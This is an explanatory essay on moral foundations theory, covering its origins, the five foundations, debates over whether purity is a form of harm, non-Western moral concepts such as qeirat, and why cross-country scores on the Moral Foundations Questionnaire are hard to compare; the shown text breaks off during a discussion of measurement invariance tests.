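# Moral foundations across cultures, and what a world majority's moral weights would ask of AI

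## What moral foundations theory says and where it came from

Moral foundations theory is a social psychology account of why moral judgments are alike in many cultures yet differ sharply between them. Its proponents argue that people judge right and wrong by several separate concerns, called moral foundations: care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity of body and spirit. They think every child is born prepared to learn all of these, and that cultures then build on them to different degrees. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph published the first version in 2004, and Haidt, Jesse Graham, Mohammad Atari and others have revised it since.

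The theory grew out of cases that older accounts of morality handled badly. In 1987, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues reported that Brahmins in India considered it wrong for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Atari, Haidt and colleagues explain in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023) that the son has broken the purity practices surrounding "death pollution". Most people in Western countries would not see either act as wrong or as an insult to the father's memory.

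Shweder's team had gathered their list of violations through fieldwork, and compared how people in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town, and Hyde Park, Illinois, judged them. According to *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, 2012), the online edition of an essay on the study, the informants were adults of both sexes and children aged five to thirteen, including Brahmins and members of "Untouchable" castes.

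### From one principle to several

Moral psychology at the time would hardly have treated the Brahmin son's case as a moral one. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern field, held that morality came down to justice. He thought children everywhere come to see why a custom is fair or unfair through practice at taking one another's point of view. In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), who oppose this view and summarize it briefly, stress that Kohlberg placed authority and group loyalty at the fourth of six stages, as something a well-developed person outgrows. Carol Gilligan objected that care for others was a second moral root that nobody could derive from justice, and Kohlberg eventually agreed. Elliot Turiel then defined the moral domain as judgments of justice, rights and welfare. He classed a rule about worship or mourning with no clear link to any of these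 as a "social convention", like a dress code.

Shweder thought that this tradition had studied only the part of morality that secular Western societies talk about most. Researchers who define morality in advance as justice and welfare are unlikely to discover that some people moralize haircuts. Shweder proposed that people around the world use one or more of three moral languages. The ethic of autonomy is about harm, rights and justice, and it protects individuals. The ethic of community is about duty, respect and loyalty, and it preserves institutions and the social order. The ethic of divinity is about purity, sanctity and sin, and it protects what is divine in each person from degradation. The rule about the son's haircut belongs mostly to the ethic of divinity, though a duty to one's father also belongs to the ethic of community. Turiel and two colleagues replied, also in 1987, that Shweder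 had underestimated how much children work out care and fairness for themselves.

Haidt had worked with Shweder and with the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who sorted human relationships into four basic models (sharing in common, ranking by authority, matching as equals, and pricing as in a market). Haidt wanted to combine the two schemes but could not, because Shweder classified what people say about morality and Fiske classified relationships. So he started again with Joseph, who studied how cultures differ in their ideas of virtue.

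In *Intuitive ethics*, Haidt and Joseph (2004) compared five works: two on what human societies share, two on how they differ, and one on the beginnings of morality in other primates. They listed the social situations that each author said people or chimpanzees react to with approval or disapproval, and counted how many of the five mentioned each situation. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity based on other research, including their own, because Judaism, Hinduism, Islam and many traditional societies regulate food, sex, washing and the handling of corpses in great detail.

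In the later chapter, Graham and colleagues credit the 2004 essay with all five foundations, but it lists only four. Loyalty is just one of the virtues under hierarchy, and an "ingroup" module appears in a footnote as the best candidate for a fifth foundation. The original list was therefore a reasoned first guess from a small sample of books, and its authors have never claimed it was complete.

### The five foundations

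Haidt and Joseph compared the foundations to taste receptors. People everywhere have the same few receptors, and the world's cuisines, though different, all have to suit the same tongue. Graham and colleagues connect each foundation to a problem that human ancestors faced over a very long time and to the emotions it typically arouses. The violations below are everyday examples.

| Foundation | Old problem behind it | An everyday violation | Typical emotions |
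|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting one's children | A boy kicks a smaller child in the playground | Compassion for the victim, anger at the culprit |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | A flatmate eats the shared food and never buys any | Anger, gratitude, guilt |
| Loyalty | Forming groups that hold together | A player tells a rival team her own side's tactics | Group pride, rage at traitors |
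| Authority | Getting on within a hierarchy | A pupil mocks a teacher in front of the class | Respect, fear |
| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | A believer eats food that his religion calls unclean | Disgust |

Each of these sensitivities now responds to far more than the problem that shaped it. Compassion first helped parents respond to their own children's distress, but baby seals and cartoon characters now trigger it too. People get angry at a vending machine that keeps their money, although it has not cheated them in the relevant sense. Haidt and Joseph point out that adults can also use these sensitivities to teach racism, by arousing disgust at a group's supposed dirtiness or anger at its supposed cheating, and that Hitler did both. Haidt and Joseph called the last foundation "purity", Graham and colleagues called it "sanctity", and Atari and colleagues returned to "purity" and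 divided fairness into equality and proportionality.

Researchers usually sort the five foundations into two groups. They call care and fairness *individualizing* because these protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. They call loyalty, authority and purity *binding* because these hold groups together and tie people into larger institutions. The labels are convenient but oversimplify a little. In *Moral Foundations Theory*, Graham and colleagues accept Ronnie Janoff-Bulman and Sana Sheikh's criticism that care and fairness need not operate only between individuals, nor the other three only at the group level. Purity fits its label least well, since much of it concerns what a person does alone with their own body.

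Some critics deny that the binding foundations should be called "moral". John Jost warned in 2009 that the word could make jingoism, blind obedience and prejudice seem respectable. Graham and colleagues concede that some of their earlier writing blurred the line between describing morality and endorsing it. They now insist that the theory only describes the moral concerns people have and leaves open which ones they ought to have. This distinction is easy to overlook when someone proposes to act on the scores.

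### The four claims

Graham and colleagues base the theory on four claims, and they say that psychologists would have to abandon the theory if any one of the claims proved false.

The boldest claim is that evolution supplies a "first draft" of the moral mind. By "innate", Haidt and his co-authors mean "organized in advance of experience", which allows for much later change. Their model case is an experiment by Susan Mineka and Michael Cook. Young rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes became afraid of a plastic snake after watching a single video of an adult monkey reacting to it with fear. Other young monkeys watched an adult react with fear to plastic flowers, but did not learn to fear them. Haidt and his co-authors suspect that children learn revenge as readily as the monkeys learned to fear snakes, and that learning to love one's enemies is more like learning to fear flowers. Christopher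 Suhler and Patricia Churchland answered that any such claim needs support from genetics and neurobiology as well as from the study of children. Graham and colleagues accept the test of child development but reject the demand for specific genes or brain circuits, arguing that it would rule out nearly every claim of innateness in psychology. Their reply seems fair, but it means that the evidence must come mostly from studies of infants and other primates.

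Culture then shapes how these innate foundations develop. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and gods throughout her childhood, and by adulthood she bows without thinking when she meets a respected stranger. A girl in a secular American home gets no such training, and she may grow up with little skill at reading rank and some suspicion of it. Both girls began with the same readiness to learn about authority. Graham and colleagues compare the foundations to five stone platforms, identical at each of a hundred sites, where local people put up different buildings. Some people build on one platform and neglect the rest, while others build across all five, so nobody could work out the platforms from a photograph of a single site.

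The third claim is that moral judgment is mostly quick intuition, and that reasoning comes afterwards to defend it. Kohlberg asked people whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife's life, and studied their reasons. Haidt and Joseph reply that most people decide within a second or two and look for reasons later. When they told American students about a family that eats its dead pet dog, the students admitted a flash of disgust and then struggled, "often comically", to justify it. Darcia Narvaez, a developmental psychologist, objects that this evidence comes from novices. Moral skill, like other skills, may begin in slow deliberation and only later become automatic. Graham and colleagues grant that they have looked too much at the first reaction and too little at how moral judgment improves with experience.

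The last claim is pluralism, which holds that because our ancestors faced many recurring social problems, the mind should contain many moral sensitivities and not one general sense of wrongness. Kurt Gray and colleagues argue instead that every moral judgment is at bottom a perception of someone harming someone else. On that account, people condemn the Brahmin son because they believe that somebody will suffer for what he did, perhaps in the next world. Graham and colleagues reply that harm explains every moral judgment only if one stretches the word to cover whatever people condemn. They also cite experiments in which people judged an accidental assault far more leniently than a deliberate one, while intention mattered much less in judgments of incest. The dispute continues, and it matters most for whether purity is a separate moral concern.

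### What counts as a foundation

Critics complained that the list of foundations was arbitrary, and in 2013, nine years after the first version, Graham and colleagues published five criteria for adding or removing a foundation.

1. People commonly apply the concern to third parties, condemning acts that do not affect them. Fairness passes easily: hunter-gatherers, merchants and college roommates all gossip about cheats.
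2. Violations trigger fast, automatic feeling. A child who gets less than the others often shows it on her face within a second.
3. The concern is culturally widespread, though it need not be visible in every society, since some cultures suppress a foundation.
4. There is evidence of innate preparedness, above all in infants and in other primates.
5. An existing evolutionary theory explains the advantage that the trait gave to those who had it.

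A candidate foundation must also differ from those already on the list. In 2013, Graham and colleagues excluded equality under this condition because they then regarded it as a special case of fairness.

The five foundations do not meet the criteria equally well, and the table in the 2013 paper shows the weakest support on the fourth, innateness. The paper cites studies of infants for care, fairness and loyalty, but none for authority. For purity, which it describes as presumably the most recently evolved foundation, it cites neither infant nor primate evidence. In 2013, the evidence for innateness was therefore weaker for authority and purity, two of the three binding foundations, than for care. The case for purity rested on its wide spread across cultures and on theories of disgust.

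The list may also be too short. In 2007 the theory's developers offered a thousand dollars to anyone who could establish another foundation or show that one of the five should go. Nobody won the full prize, but three entries, proposing liberty, efficiency and ownership, each won half. The ownership proposal came from Polly Wiessner, an anthropologist who had found disputes over property even among the !Kung, a foraging people of southern Africa.

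### WEIRD samples

Most psychology research has studied people from societies that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, which Joseph Henrich and his colleagues labeled WEIRD in 2010. The choice of population may matter little for many questions, such as how the eye adapts to the dark, but it plausibly matters a great deal for morality. Graham and colleagues call WEIRD societies "arguably the worst places to look for moral foundations", because these societies have narrowed the moral domain to leave individuals free to pursue their own projects. They would give extra weight to hunter-gatherers, whose way of life is probably closer to the one in which the foundations evolved.

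A researcher who tests mainly WEIRD people can therefore mistake a local habit for human nature. If loyalty and purity carry little weight in the sample, they will look like minor concerns, or like the conventions that Turiel distinguished from morality. Concerns that matter greatly elsewhere may be left off the list of foundations, as ownership was until an anthropologist raised it. Moral foundations theory runs less of this risk than Kohlberg's did, because it drew on Shweder's work in India from the start. But its first questionnaire relied heavily on volunteers from the website YourMorals.org, so the theory still needs testing in several cultures.

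The theory's best-known result comes from the United States, where Haidt and Graham applied it in 2007 to disputes between liberals and conservatives. Liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and conservatives score higher on loyalty, authority and purity. Atari and colleagues report that other researchers have replicated this several times. Conservatives in these data also value care and fairness. Haidt and Joseph had already remarked in 2004 that American conservatives and American Muslims valued kindness and fairness alongside respect for authority and spiritual purity, while liberals relied more heavily on concerns about suffering and reciprocity. A higher loyalty score shows that a person endorses loyalty more strongly than someone else does, but not that the person would put loyalty before care when the two conflict. A conservative who scores high on all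 five foundations may still rank care first.

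## Loyalty, authority and purity as moral concerns

An act that violates loyalty, authority or purity usually hurts somebody as well. A soldier who sells plans to the enemy gets people killed, and a teenager who insults her grandfather makes him unhappy. Testing whether these concerns count morally on their own requires examples of acts that violate one of them without harming or cheating anyone.

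### Loyalty

Atari and colleagues define loyalty as a set of intuitions about cooperating with one's own group and competing with other groups. The group may be a family, a team or a nation. The concern arises when a member sides with outsiders, deserts when the others need her, or treats the group's symbols with contempt. For example, a woman watching a World Cup final alone at home might cheer for the country playing against her own because she prefers their shirts. This harms no one, so someone who still finds it a little shameful is judging by loyalty.

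Loyalty is easy to confuse with care for one's kin. A father who gets up at night for a crying baby is responding to its distress, which counts as care in moral foundations theory, and he would probably feel something similar for a stranger's baby. A sister who will not tell the police where her brother is hiding, even if she thinks he deserves prison, is acting out of loyalty, because her reason is that he is her brother.

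*Judgments toward displays of national (dis)loyalty* (2024) found that people valued loyalty even in citizens of an adversary nation, especially when their own side's interests were not involved. This suggests that loyalty is more than favouritism, since people who cared only about their own side ought to welcome disloyalty on the other. Participants did judge members of their own nation differently from members of other nations, and more so if they valued what psychologists call conservation (security, conformity and tradition). One study, with samples of 603 and 111 people, covered symbolic displays of loyalty and disloyalty at a time of tension between the United States and China. Two more, with 300 and 217 people, covered concrete acts and the conflict between Israel and Iran.

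So people apply loyalty to third parties, which is one of the theory's own tests for a moral concern. The proviso about interests is a large one, though, because the evidence for a general principle of loyalty is weakest where loyalty conflicts with advantage, as when an enemy officer defects with useful documents.

### Authority

Authority covers deference to legitimate authorities and the defence of traditions, which people value as sources of stability. Deference to a legitimate authority differs from fear of punishment. A shopkeeper who empties the till for an armed robber obeys him but does not respect him, and owes him no respect. Suppose instead that everyone at a school reunion stands when the old headmaster comes in, except one former pupil who stays in his chair with his phone. The headmaster is too short-sighted to notice and has had no power over anyone in the room for thirty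 years, so people who think the pupil should have stood are not thinking about penalties.

To tell respect from fear, it helps to ask whether a person would still think the act wrong if she were certain to get away with it, and whether she minds when somebody else does it. The part of the definition about tradition doesn't require a superior. For example, a family that stops saying the grace its grandparents always said breaks with tradition without defying anyone alive.

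### Purity

Purity is about avoiding contamination and degradation of body and spirit. It most often concerns food, sex, corpses and sacred things. In *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others*, psychologists compare sticking a pin into a child's palm with cooking and eating human flesh. If the eater got the flesh privately from someone already dead, the only obvious victim is the eater. The researchers suggest that people use whether an act affects oneself or someone else as a cue to whether it is impure or harmful.

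*The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts* similarly argues that purity norms protect people for their own benefit, and that this may explain why people care less about the circumstances of an impure act. It cites the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on taboos in Akan society in Ghana.

Disgust often accompanies purity concerns, but people can find something disgusting without thinking it wrong, such as stepping in dog dirt. Religious rules and purity overlap only in part. A Muslim who sleeps through the dawn prayer has neglected a duty to God without necessarily polluting himself, and an atheist can have a purity concern, such as feeling that heroin or casual sex degrades a person. Psychologists have argued longest over the line between purity and harm.

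### Offences that hurt nobody

Shweder's comparison of Bhubaneswar and Hyde Park could not settle that dispute, because the same act could mean different things in the two places. Turiel and his colleagues gave the example of a rule in Bhubaneswar that widows should not eat fish. Americans take the rule for an arbitrary custom, but people in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stirs a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on her urges and wrong her dead husband by offending his spirit. Indians and Americans might then share a single morality and disagree only about the effects of eating fish.

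Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, designed their study to meet this objection. They wrote stories meant to offend without hurting anyone, and asked each participant whether anyone was hurt. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. In another, a son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but is too busy to go. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in a hiding place. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a supermarket chicken before cooking and eating it. For comparison, the researchers added a girl who pushes a boy off a swing, a boy who ignores his school's uniform rule, and a man who eats everything with his hands.

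The 360 participants came from Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor northeast and Porto Alegre in the richer and more European south. In each city the researchers interviewed 30 adults and 30 children aged ten to twelve from each of two social classes. The better-off adults were university students. The poorer adults were members of a night-school class in Recife, people recruited outside a McDonald's in West Philadelphia, and maids, gardeners and other labourers who worked in the students' homes in Porto Alegre. Philadelphia's Board of Education would not allow the story of the kissing siblings in its public schools, so children there heard about a boy who makes himself vomit so that he can eat more candy.

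After each story, the interviewer asked how wrong the act was and why, whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing it would bother the participant, and whether the person should be stopped or punished. The sixth question was whether both customs are all right if people in one foreign country do this often and people in another never do. The last two questions matter most, because someone who wants the act stopped and also condemns it in a country where it is normal is treating it as a moral wrong. The table gives the adults' answers as percentages averaged over the five offensive stories.

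| Adults | Someone is hurt | It would bother me | Stop or punish | Wrong in any country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 40 | 61 | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, students | 41 | 50 | 35 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 51 | 63 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, students | 35 | 44 | 34 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 34 | 73 | 63 | 63 |
| Philadelphia, students | 28 | 65 | 19 | 14 |

Class divided the adults far more than country did. None of the 30 students in Philadelphia wanted the woman with the flag stopped or punished, but half of the poorer adults there did, as did 63 percent of the poorer adults in Recife. The adults' answers about punishment did not differ reliably between the cities. City mattered more among the children. The poorer children in Recife said the acts were wrong in any country 93 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the better-off children in Philadelphia.

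The adult groups did not differ reliably in how much harm they saw, which weakens the idea that the poorer groups noticed more victims. Haidt and colleagues also excluded every answer in which the person had named a victim or said that the act would not bother them, and the gap between the classes remained. Weaker feelings do not explain why the students condemned less. Philadelphians were the most bothered of all, yet their students were the most permissive group in the study. These students seem to have thought that their own disgust gave them no right to condemn.

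The researchers then checked which answer better matched people's verdicts. Among the groups that mostly did not condemn the acts (the three sets of students and the better-off Philadelphia children), a person's view on whether anyone was hurt matched the verdict 66 percent of the time, and being bothered matched it 55 percent of the time. Seven of the other eight groups mostly condemned the acts, and for them the figures were 56 percent for harm and 70 percent for being bothered. The Philadelphia students appealed to harm, rights or free choice in 59 percent of their explanations, compared with 15 percent for the poorer adults of Recife, who more often spoke of respect and duty or just restated the rule. Hardly anyone mentioned sin, disgust or human dignity, except about the chicken.

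Sixty percent of adults wanted the boy without a uniform stopped or punished, but only 17 percent thought a country without the custom was in the wrong. Turiel would call wearing a uniform a social convention, and many psychologists use the question about foreign countries to test whether a judgment is moral. It is a poor test for authority, because the duty is to follow the legitimate rules of one's own school. People can believe that everyone has this duty while accepting that the rules differ.

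The study has limits. Each group had only thirty people, and in Philadelphia all the better-off participants were white, while all the poorer ones were black and mostly Baptist. A majority of adults also saw some possible harm in the story of the siblings. The class difference is still hard to dismiss, because it appeared in every city. Haidt later wrote that the variation between classes within each country was much greater than the variation between the two countries. Students therefore don't represent a whole country well, and a study of only Recife's students would have made Brazil look far more permissive than a study of only the night-school pupils there.

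### Whether impurity is a kind of harm

Kurt Gray and his colleagues think that the word "harmless" in such experiments reflects the researchers' opinion, not the participants'. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that people recognize immorality using a mental template in which an agent acts on purpose and a vulnerable victim suffers damage. Who can be a victim depends on culture. In the case of the Brahmin son, the victim is the dead father, because Brahmins believe his soul cannot reach the afterlife if his son eats chicken. Schein and Gray accept that people hold many different values but deny that each has its own mental mechanism.

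Critics focus mainly on purity. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) collected 158 papers published between 1990 and 2019 that define the term, and found about nine understandings of it, from respecting God to not eating gross things. Researchers have counted selling one's soul, keeping an untidy room and deliberately wearing mismatched clothes as impure. Gray and his co-authors argue that the term covers such different acts because psychologists took up purity as the counterexample to harm-based accounts of morality, so in practice "impure" came to mean "wrong without an obvious victim". This variety also makes theories about purity hard to refute, since a defender can pick another impure act when the first one doesn't fit the prediction.

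Gray and his co-authors also cite work in which people's ratings of how impure and how harmful an act is correlate above 0.86, so high that the two ratings hardly seem to measure different things. Schein, Ritter and Gray, in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, report three studies in which perceived harm accounted for the link between disgust and condemnation, in many cases entirely. Psychologists had proposed three marks of a purity violation: the witness feels disgust, the act taints the wrongdoer's soul, and intention matters less. Kollareth and Russell (2023), in *Purity is not a distinct moral domain*, conclude that none of the three is unique to purity.

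The best reply, already made in the 1993 paper, is that people may condemn an act first and look for a victim afterwards. One child, asked why the woman should not clean with the flag, hesitantly suggested that it might clog the drain. A correlation between harm and wrongness cannot show which judgment came first. The statistics in the disgust studies cannot show this either if people's harm ratings follow from their verdicts. Gray could answer that a yes-or-no question about victims misses a faint sense of harm, and that adults still named a victim in 38 percent of cases. That is a fair objection to the 1993 study, but it does not explain why, in the groups that condemned most, being bothered by an act predicted condemnation better than harm did.

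Suicide is a more awkward case for the harm theory because it clearly harms someone. Psychologists at Boston University and Boston College found that the main predictors of people's condemnation of suicide were the belief that it taints the soul and a general concern about purity. When critics disputed the result, the team reanalysed the data with new exclusions and stood by it.

A reply on the blog of SPSP, a professional society for personality and social psychology, compared Gray's theory to the Volkswagen diesels that behaved differently during emissions tests. The reply suggested that the theory was too good to be true because it promised simplicity, a better fit with the evidence and more room for cultural differences all at once.

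Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, trace moral differences between cultures and parties to different perceptions of harm. Jake Womick, Gray, Pratt and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, asked whom people regard as easily hurt and sorted the answers into four clusters: the environment, the marginalized, the powerful and the divine. Liberals tended to divide the world into vulnerable groups and invulnerable oppressors, while conservatives saw vulnerability as an individual matter and as more evenly spread. When the researchers shifted these assumptions experimentally, moral judgments shifted too. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, summarizes the finding as liberals and conservatives sharing a morality of preventing harm but disagreeing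 about who needs protecting.

The experiments make it plausible that perceived harm drives some moral judgments, but they do not show that it drives all of them. If the divine counts as a possible victim, blasphemy and pollution are harms by definition, so the two theories predict much the same answers from a devout person. The remaining dispute is whether the mind has one mechanism or several, which matters more to psychologists than to someone who only wants to know what people in Recife condemn.

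### Morality as cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues accept that morality is plural, but they base their list on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do. They hold that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation, and they derive seven: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting what others already possess. Loyalty appears as helping one's group, and authority as deferring to superiors. Because helping kin is a separate rule, the list distinguishes family feeling from group loyalty more sharply than moral foundations theory does. Purity is not on the list. A person can need to avoid infection even when alone, so on this view avoiding it becomes a moral matter only when it affects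 cooperation.

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for the seven behaviours. In 961 of 962 observations, people regarded the behaviour as morally good. This is strong evidence that the seven are widespread, but it does not count against purity, because the researchers looked only for cooperative behaviour.

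A related proposal does explain some purity rules. Léo Fitouchi, Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard argue that people condemn gluttony, drink and lust because they think indulgence wears down the self-control that reliable partners need. Fitouchi and Daniel Nettle published a related study in 2025 on why people moralize harmless bodily pleasures. Graham, Atari and colleagues replied to the original proposal in 2023. They called it useful and innovative, but denied that the purity foundation was ever unrelated to cooperation. They also rejected the step from "morality serves cooperation" to "moral thinking is all about harm or fairness". That step looks like a mistake, since a disposition can evolve because it makes people better partners even if they never think about partnership, much as hunger keeps people alive even if they never think about survival. Gray's group objected to the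 self-control explanation on the grounds that few people think a mourner who eats chicken is less likely to repay a loan.

### The charge of authoritarianism

John Jost later supported his objection to calling the binding concerns "moral" with data. In *Another Look at Moral Foundations Theory*, Matthew Kugler, Jost and Sharareh Noorbaloochi (2014) point out that political psychologists had for decades studied much the same attitudes as authoritarianism: submission to established authority, attachment to convention, and hostility to those who break it. They measured authoritarianism and the moral foundations, along with social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to stand above others. Conservatives' higher scores on loyalty, authority and purity were statistically attributable to their greater authoritarianism, while liberals' higher scores on care and fairness were associated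 with their lower social dominance orientation. People who scored high on the binding foundations were also more hostile to other groups and more willing to support discrimination, while those who scored high on care and fairness were less hostile and less willing to support it.

Atari and colleagues recall that the theory's own proponents found part of this pattern in their first validation study, where authority scores rose with right-wing authoritarianism and fairness scores fell with social dominance. The correlations are therefore accepted, but their meaning is disputed. Questionnaires on authoritarianism include items on obedience, tradition and sexual morals, so they partly measure concern for authority and purity. Showing that authoritarianism "explains" these concerns is therefore less impressive than it sounds. It also leaves open whether authoritarian people come to value loyalty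 or people who value loyalty come to sound authoritarian.

The theory's developers usually reply that it describes moral concerns without endorsing them. That reply addresses the label, but the finding about hostility holds whatever the concerns are called. Anyone who proposes giving loyalty more weight in a decision should expect some of the partiality to come with it. The Israel–Iran study found a milder form of the same pattern.

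### Moral ideas first described outside the West

The three concerns come from a theory that American psychologists assembled, and they may not capture ideas that people elsewhere use every day. In 2020, Atari, Graham and Morteza Dehghani looked for such ideas in Iran by building a list of values from what Iranians described. The most distinctive was *qeirat*, a form of honour. It obliges a man to guard and protect the women of his family, his partner, his wider kin and his country, and under some circumstances to retaliate violently against anyone who insults the family's reputation.

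Each of the three foundations covers part of this. Protecting kin and country resembles loyalty, the concern with women's sexual conduct resembles purity, and the man's role as guardian rests on traditional authority. But a man who hears a stranger insult his sister in the street and walks on has failed badly by the standard of *qeirat*, though he has not joined the other side, defied a superior or defiled anything. One could stretch loyalty to cover him, but its definition does not mention reputation. The theory's developers now list honour among the candidates for an additional foundation.

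The same research raised a doubt about the boundaries between the foundations. In the American data, answers about care and fairness formed one cluster, and answers about loyalty, authority and purity formed another, with no links between the two. The Iranian answers formed a single, more densely connected network. Cases that isolate one concern may therefore seem more natural to an American reader than to an Iranian one.

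Emma Buchtel and colleagues (2015), in *Immorality East and West*, asked Chinese and Western participants for examples of immoral behaviour and examined what the examples had in common. Westerners tied the word "immoral" closely to harm, while Chinese participants were more likely to use it for uncivilized conduct, whether or not it was especially harmful. The researchers connect this with the Confucian tradition, which treats civility as fundamental to moral excellence.

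None of the three foundations covers spitting in the street well. It is disgusting, which suggests purity, and it flouts public order, which suggests authority. But people mainly object that the spitter lacks cultivation and consideration for the strangers around him, which also involves care. Gray's theory does not explain the Chinese examples well either, because they were not the most harmful acts. Part of the difference may lie in the vocabulary. *Bu daode*, the usual translation of "immoral", may cover more of what English speakers would call bad manners, in which case a translated question about immorality does not mean quite the same thing.

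## The first questionnaire and why its country scores could not be compared

The problem with *bu daode* can recur in any question translated for use in different countries. Most of the evidence on how strongly people endorse the five foundations comes from such questions, in the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008). Psychologists now call it MFQ-1 to distinguish it from a 2023 revision. According to Atari and colleagues, hundreds of studies across dozens of cultures have used MFQ-1.

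### Thirty items and five scores

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ-1) has 30 scored items, six for each foundation, in two halves. In the first half, people rate how relevant each of 15 considerations is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). In the second half, they rate their agreement with 15 moral statements, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table paraphrases one item from each half for every foundation.

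| Foundation | How relevant is it whether... | How far do you agree that... |
|---|---|---|
| Care | someone suffered emotionally | hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do |
| Fairness | some people got different treatment from others | laws should above all ensure fair treatment for everyone |
| Loyalty | someone's action showed love of country | you are proud of your country's history |
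| Authority | someone showed a lack of respect for authority | all children need to learn respect for authority |
| Purity | someone violated standards of purity and decency | people should not do disgusting things, even if nobody is harmed |

Two further questions catch people who are not paying attention. One asks how relevant someone's math ability is to right and wrong.

Each foundation's score is the sum of six answers and runs from 0 to 30. In the self-scoring version, Graham and colleagues give the averages for politically moderate Americans as 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. The 7.6-point gap between care and purity reflects the choice of items as well as the priorities of moderate Americans, because some items are easier to agree with than others. For example, one purity item concerns whether someone acted in a way that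 God would approve of. An atheist with strong purity concerns will probably answer 0 to that item and lose up to five points.

### The comparison of East and West

Graham and five co-authors published the main validation of MFQ-1 in 2011. They also compared respondents from South, East and Southeast Asia with those from the United States, Canada, Britain and Western Europe. The Asian respondents were more concerned about loyalty and purity, and very slightly more concerned about care, fairness and authority. This fitted what anthropologists and psychologists already believed about collectivism in Asia and the place of purity in South Asian religious life. All the differences were small, though, and the differences between men and women or between liberals and conservatives within one culture could well be larger.

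Every respondent had found the American research website YourMorals.org and answered in English. Iurino and Saucier (2020), whose work Atari and colleagues cite, calculated that 94.7 percent of the people in the 2011 data came from Western industrialized democracies. The other 5.3 percent came from Eastern Europe, Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and all of Asia. The Asian respondents read English comfortably and spent free time learning about their own morals on an academic site. In Haidt's study in Brazil and Philadelphia, adults differed far more by class than by country, so volunteers like these are a poor guide to what most people in India or Indonesia think. They probably resemble Western respondents more than their neighbours do, in which case the 2011 comparison understated the differences, but nobody can tell from the data.

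Perfectly representative samples from each country would have solved only part of the problem, because the same answer could still reflect different concerns in different countries.

### What it takes to compare two averages

Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. The usual way to test it starts from a simple model of how a person arrives at an answer, which Sokolov (2021), in *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, sets out for political scientists:

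answer = intercept + loading × concern + error

The concern is what researchers want to measure, such as how much purity matters to someone, and they have to infer it from the answers. The loading is how much the answer to an item rises when the concern rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer people give when the concern is at zero, and it reflects everything besides the concern that makes an item easy or hard to agree with. The error is whatever else affected a particular person's answer, such as a misread word.

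Suppose that people in two countries, one religious and one secular, have the same average concern for purity, at level 2. All six purity items have a loading of 1 and an intercept of 0.5, except that the item about God's approval has an intercept of 1.7 in the religious country, because people there learn as children that God's approval matters in every question of right and wrong, whatever they feel about pollution. In a large sample the errors cancel out.

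In the secular country, the average answer to each item is 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 2.5, and the six items add up to 15. In the religious country, five items also average 2.5, but the item about God averages 1.7 + 1 × 2 = 3.7, so the total is 16.2. The religious country scores 1.2 points higher although its people are no more concerned about purity. An unequal intercept can also hide a real difference. If purity concern in the secular country were 2.2 instead of 2, each item there would average 2.7 and the total would be 16.2. The two countries would then have the same score, although people in the secular one would care more about purity.

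Researchers check for this in steps, each stricter than the one before.

- **Configural invariance** means that the same items go together in every country. If the item about betraying one's group went with the loyalty items in Canada but with the purity items in Peru, the two countries' loyalty scores would not measure the same thing.
- **Metric invariance** adds equal loadings, so that one more unit of concern raises the answer by the same amount everywhere. Researchers can then compare relationships, for instance whether purity goes with religious attendance as strongly in Turkey as in Spain. They still cannot compare averages, since the example above has equal loadings throughout.
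- **Scalar invariance** adds equal intercepts. Only then does a higher average imply a stronger concern.

At each step, researchers force the parameters to be equal across countries and see how much worse the model fits the answers. They commonly measure fit with the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit and should ideally exceed .95. Sokolov reports a popular guideline under which loadings count as different if the index falls by more than .01 and two other indices also worsen, though some methodologists accept a larger loss of fit when there are more than ten countries.

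A questionnaire that passes every step still has two problems. If people in one country give higher answers to every item, perhaps out of a habit of agreeing, no single item stands out and the shift appears in the model as a stronger concern. The tests also compare the same item across countries, not one foundation with another, so they cannot show that anyone puts purity before care.

### How MFQ-1 did on the tests

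Iurino and Saucier ran one of the broadest tests. They analyzed answers to the short form of MFQ-1, which keeps four items per foundation, from about 8,000 people at universities and colleges in 27 countries in 2012. The countries included Tanzania, Nepal, Peru, Japan and the United States. They divided the countries into three sets of nine so that, if the model failed, they could revise it on one set and test the revision on another.

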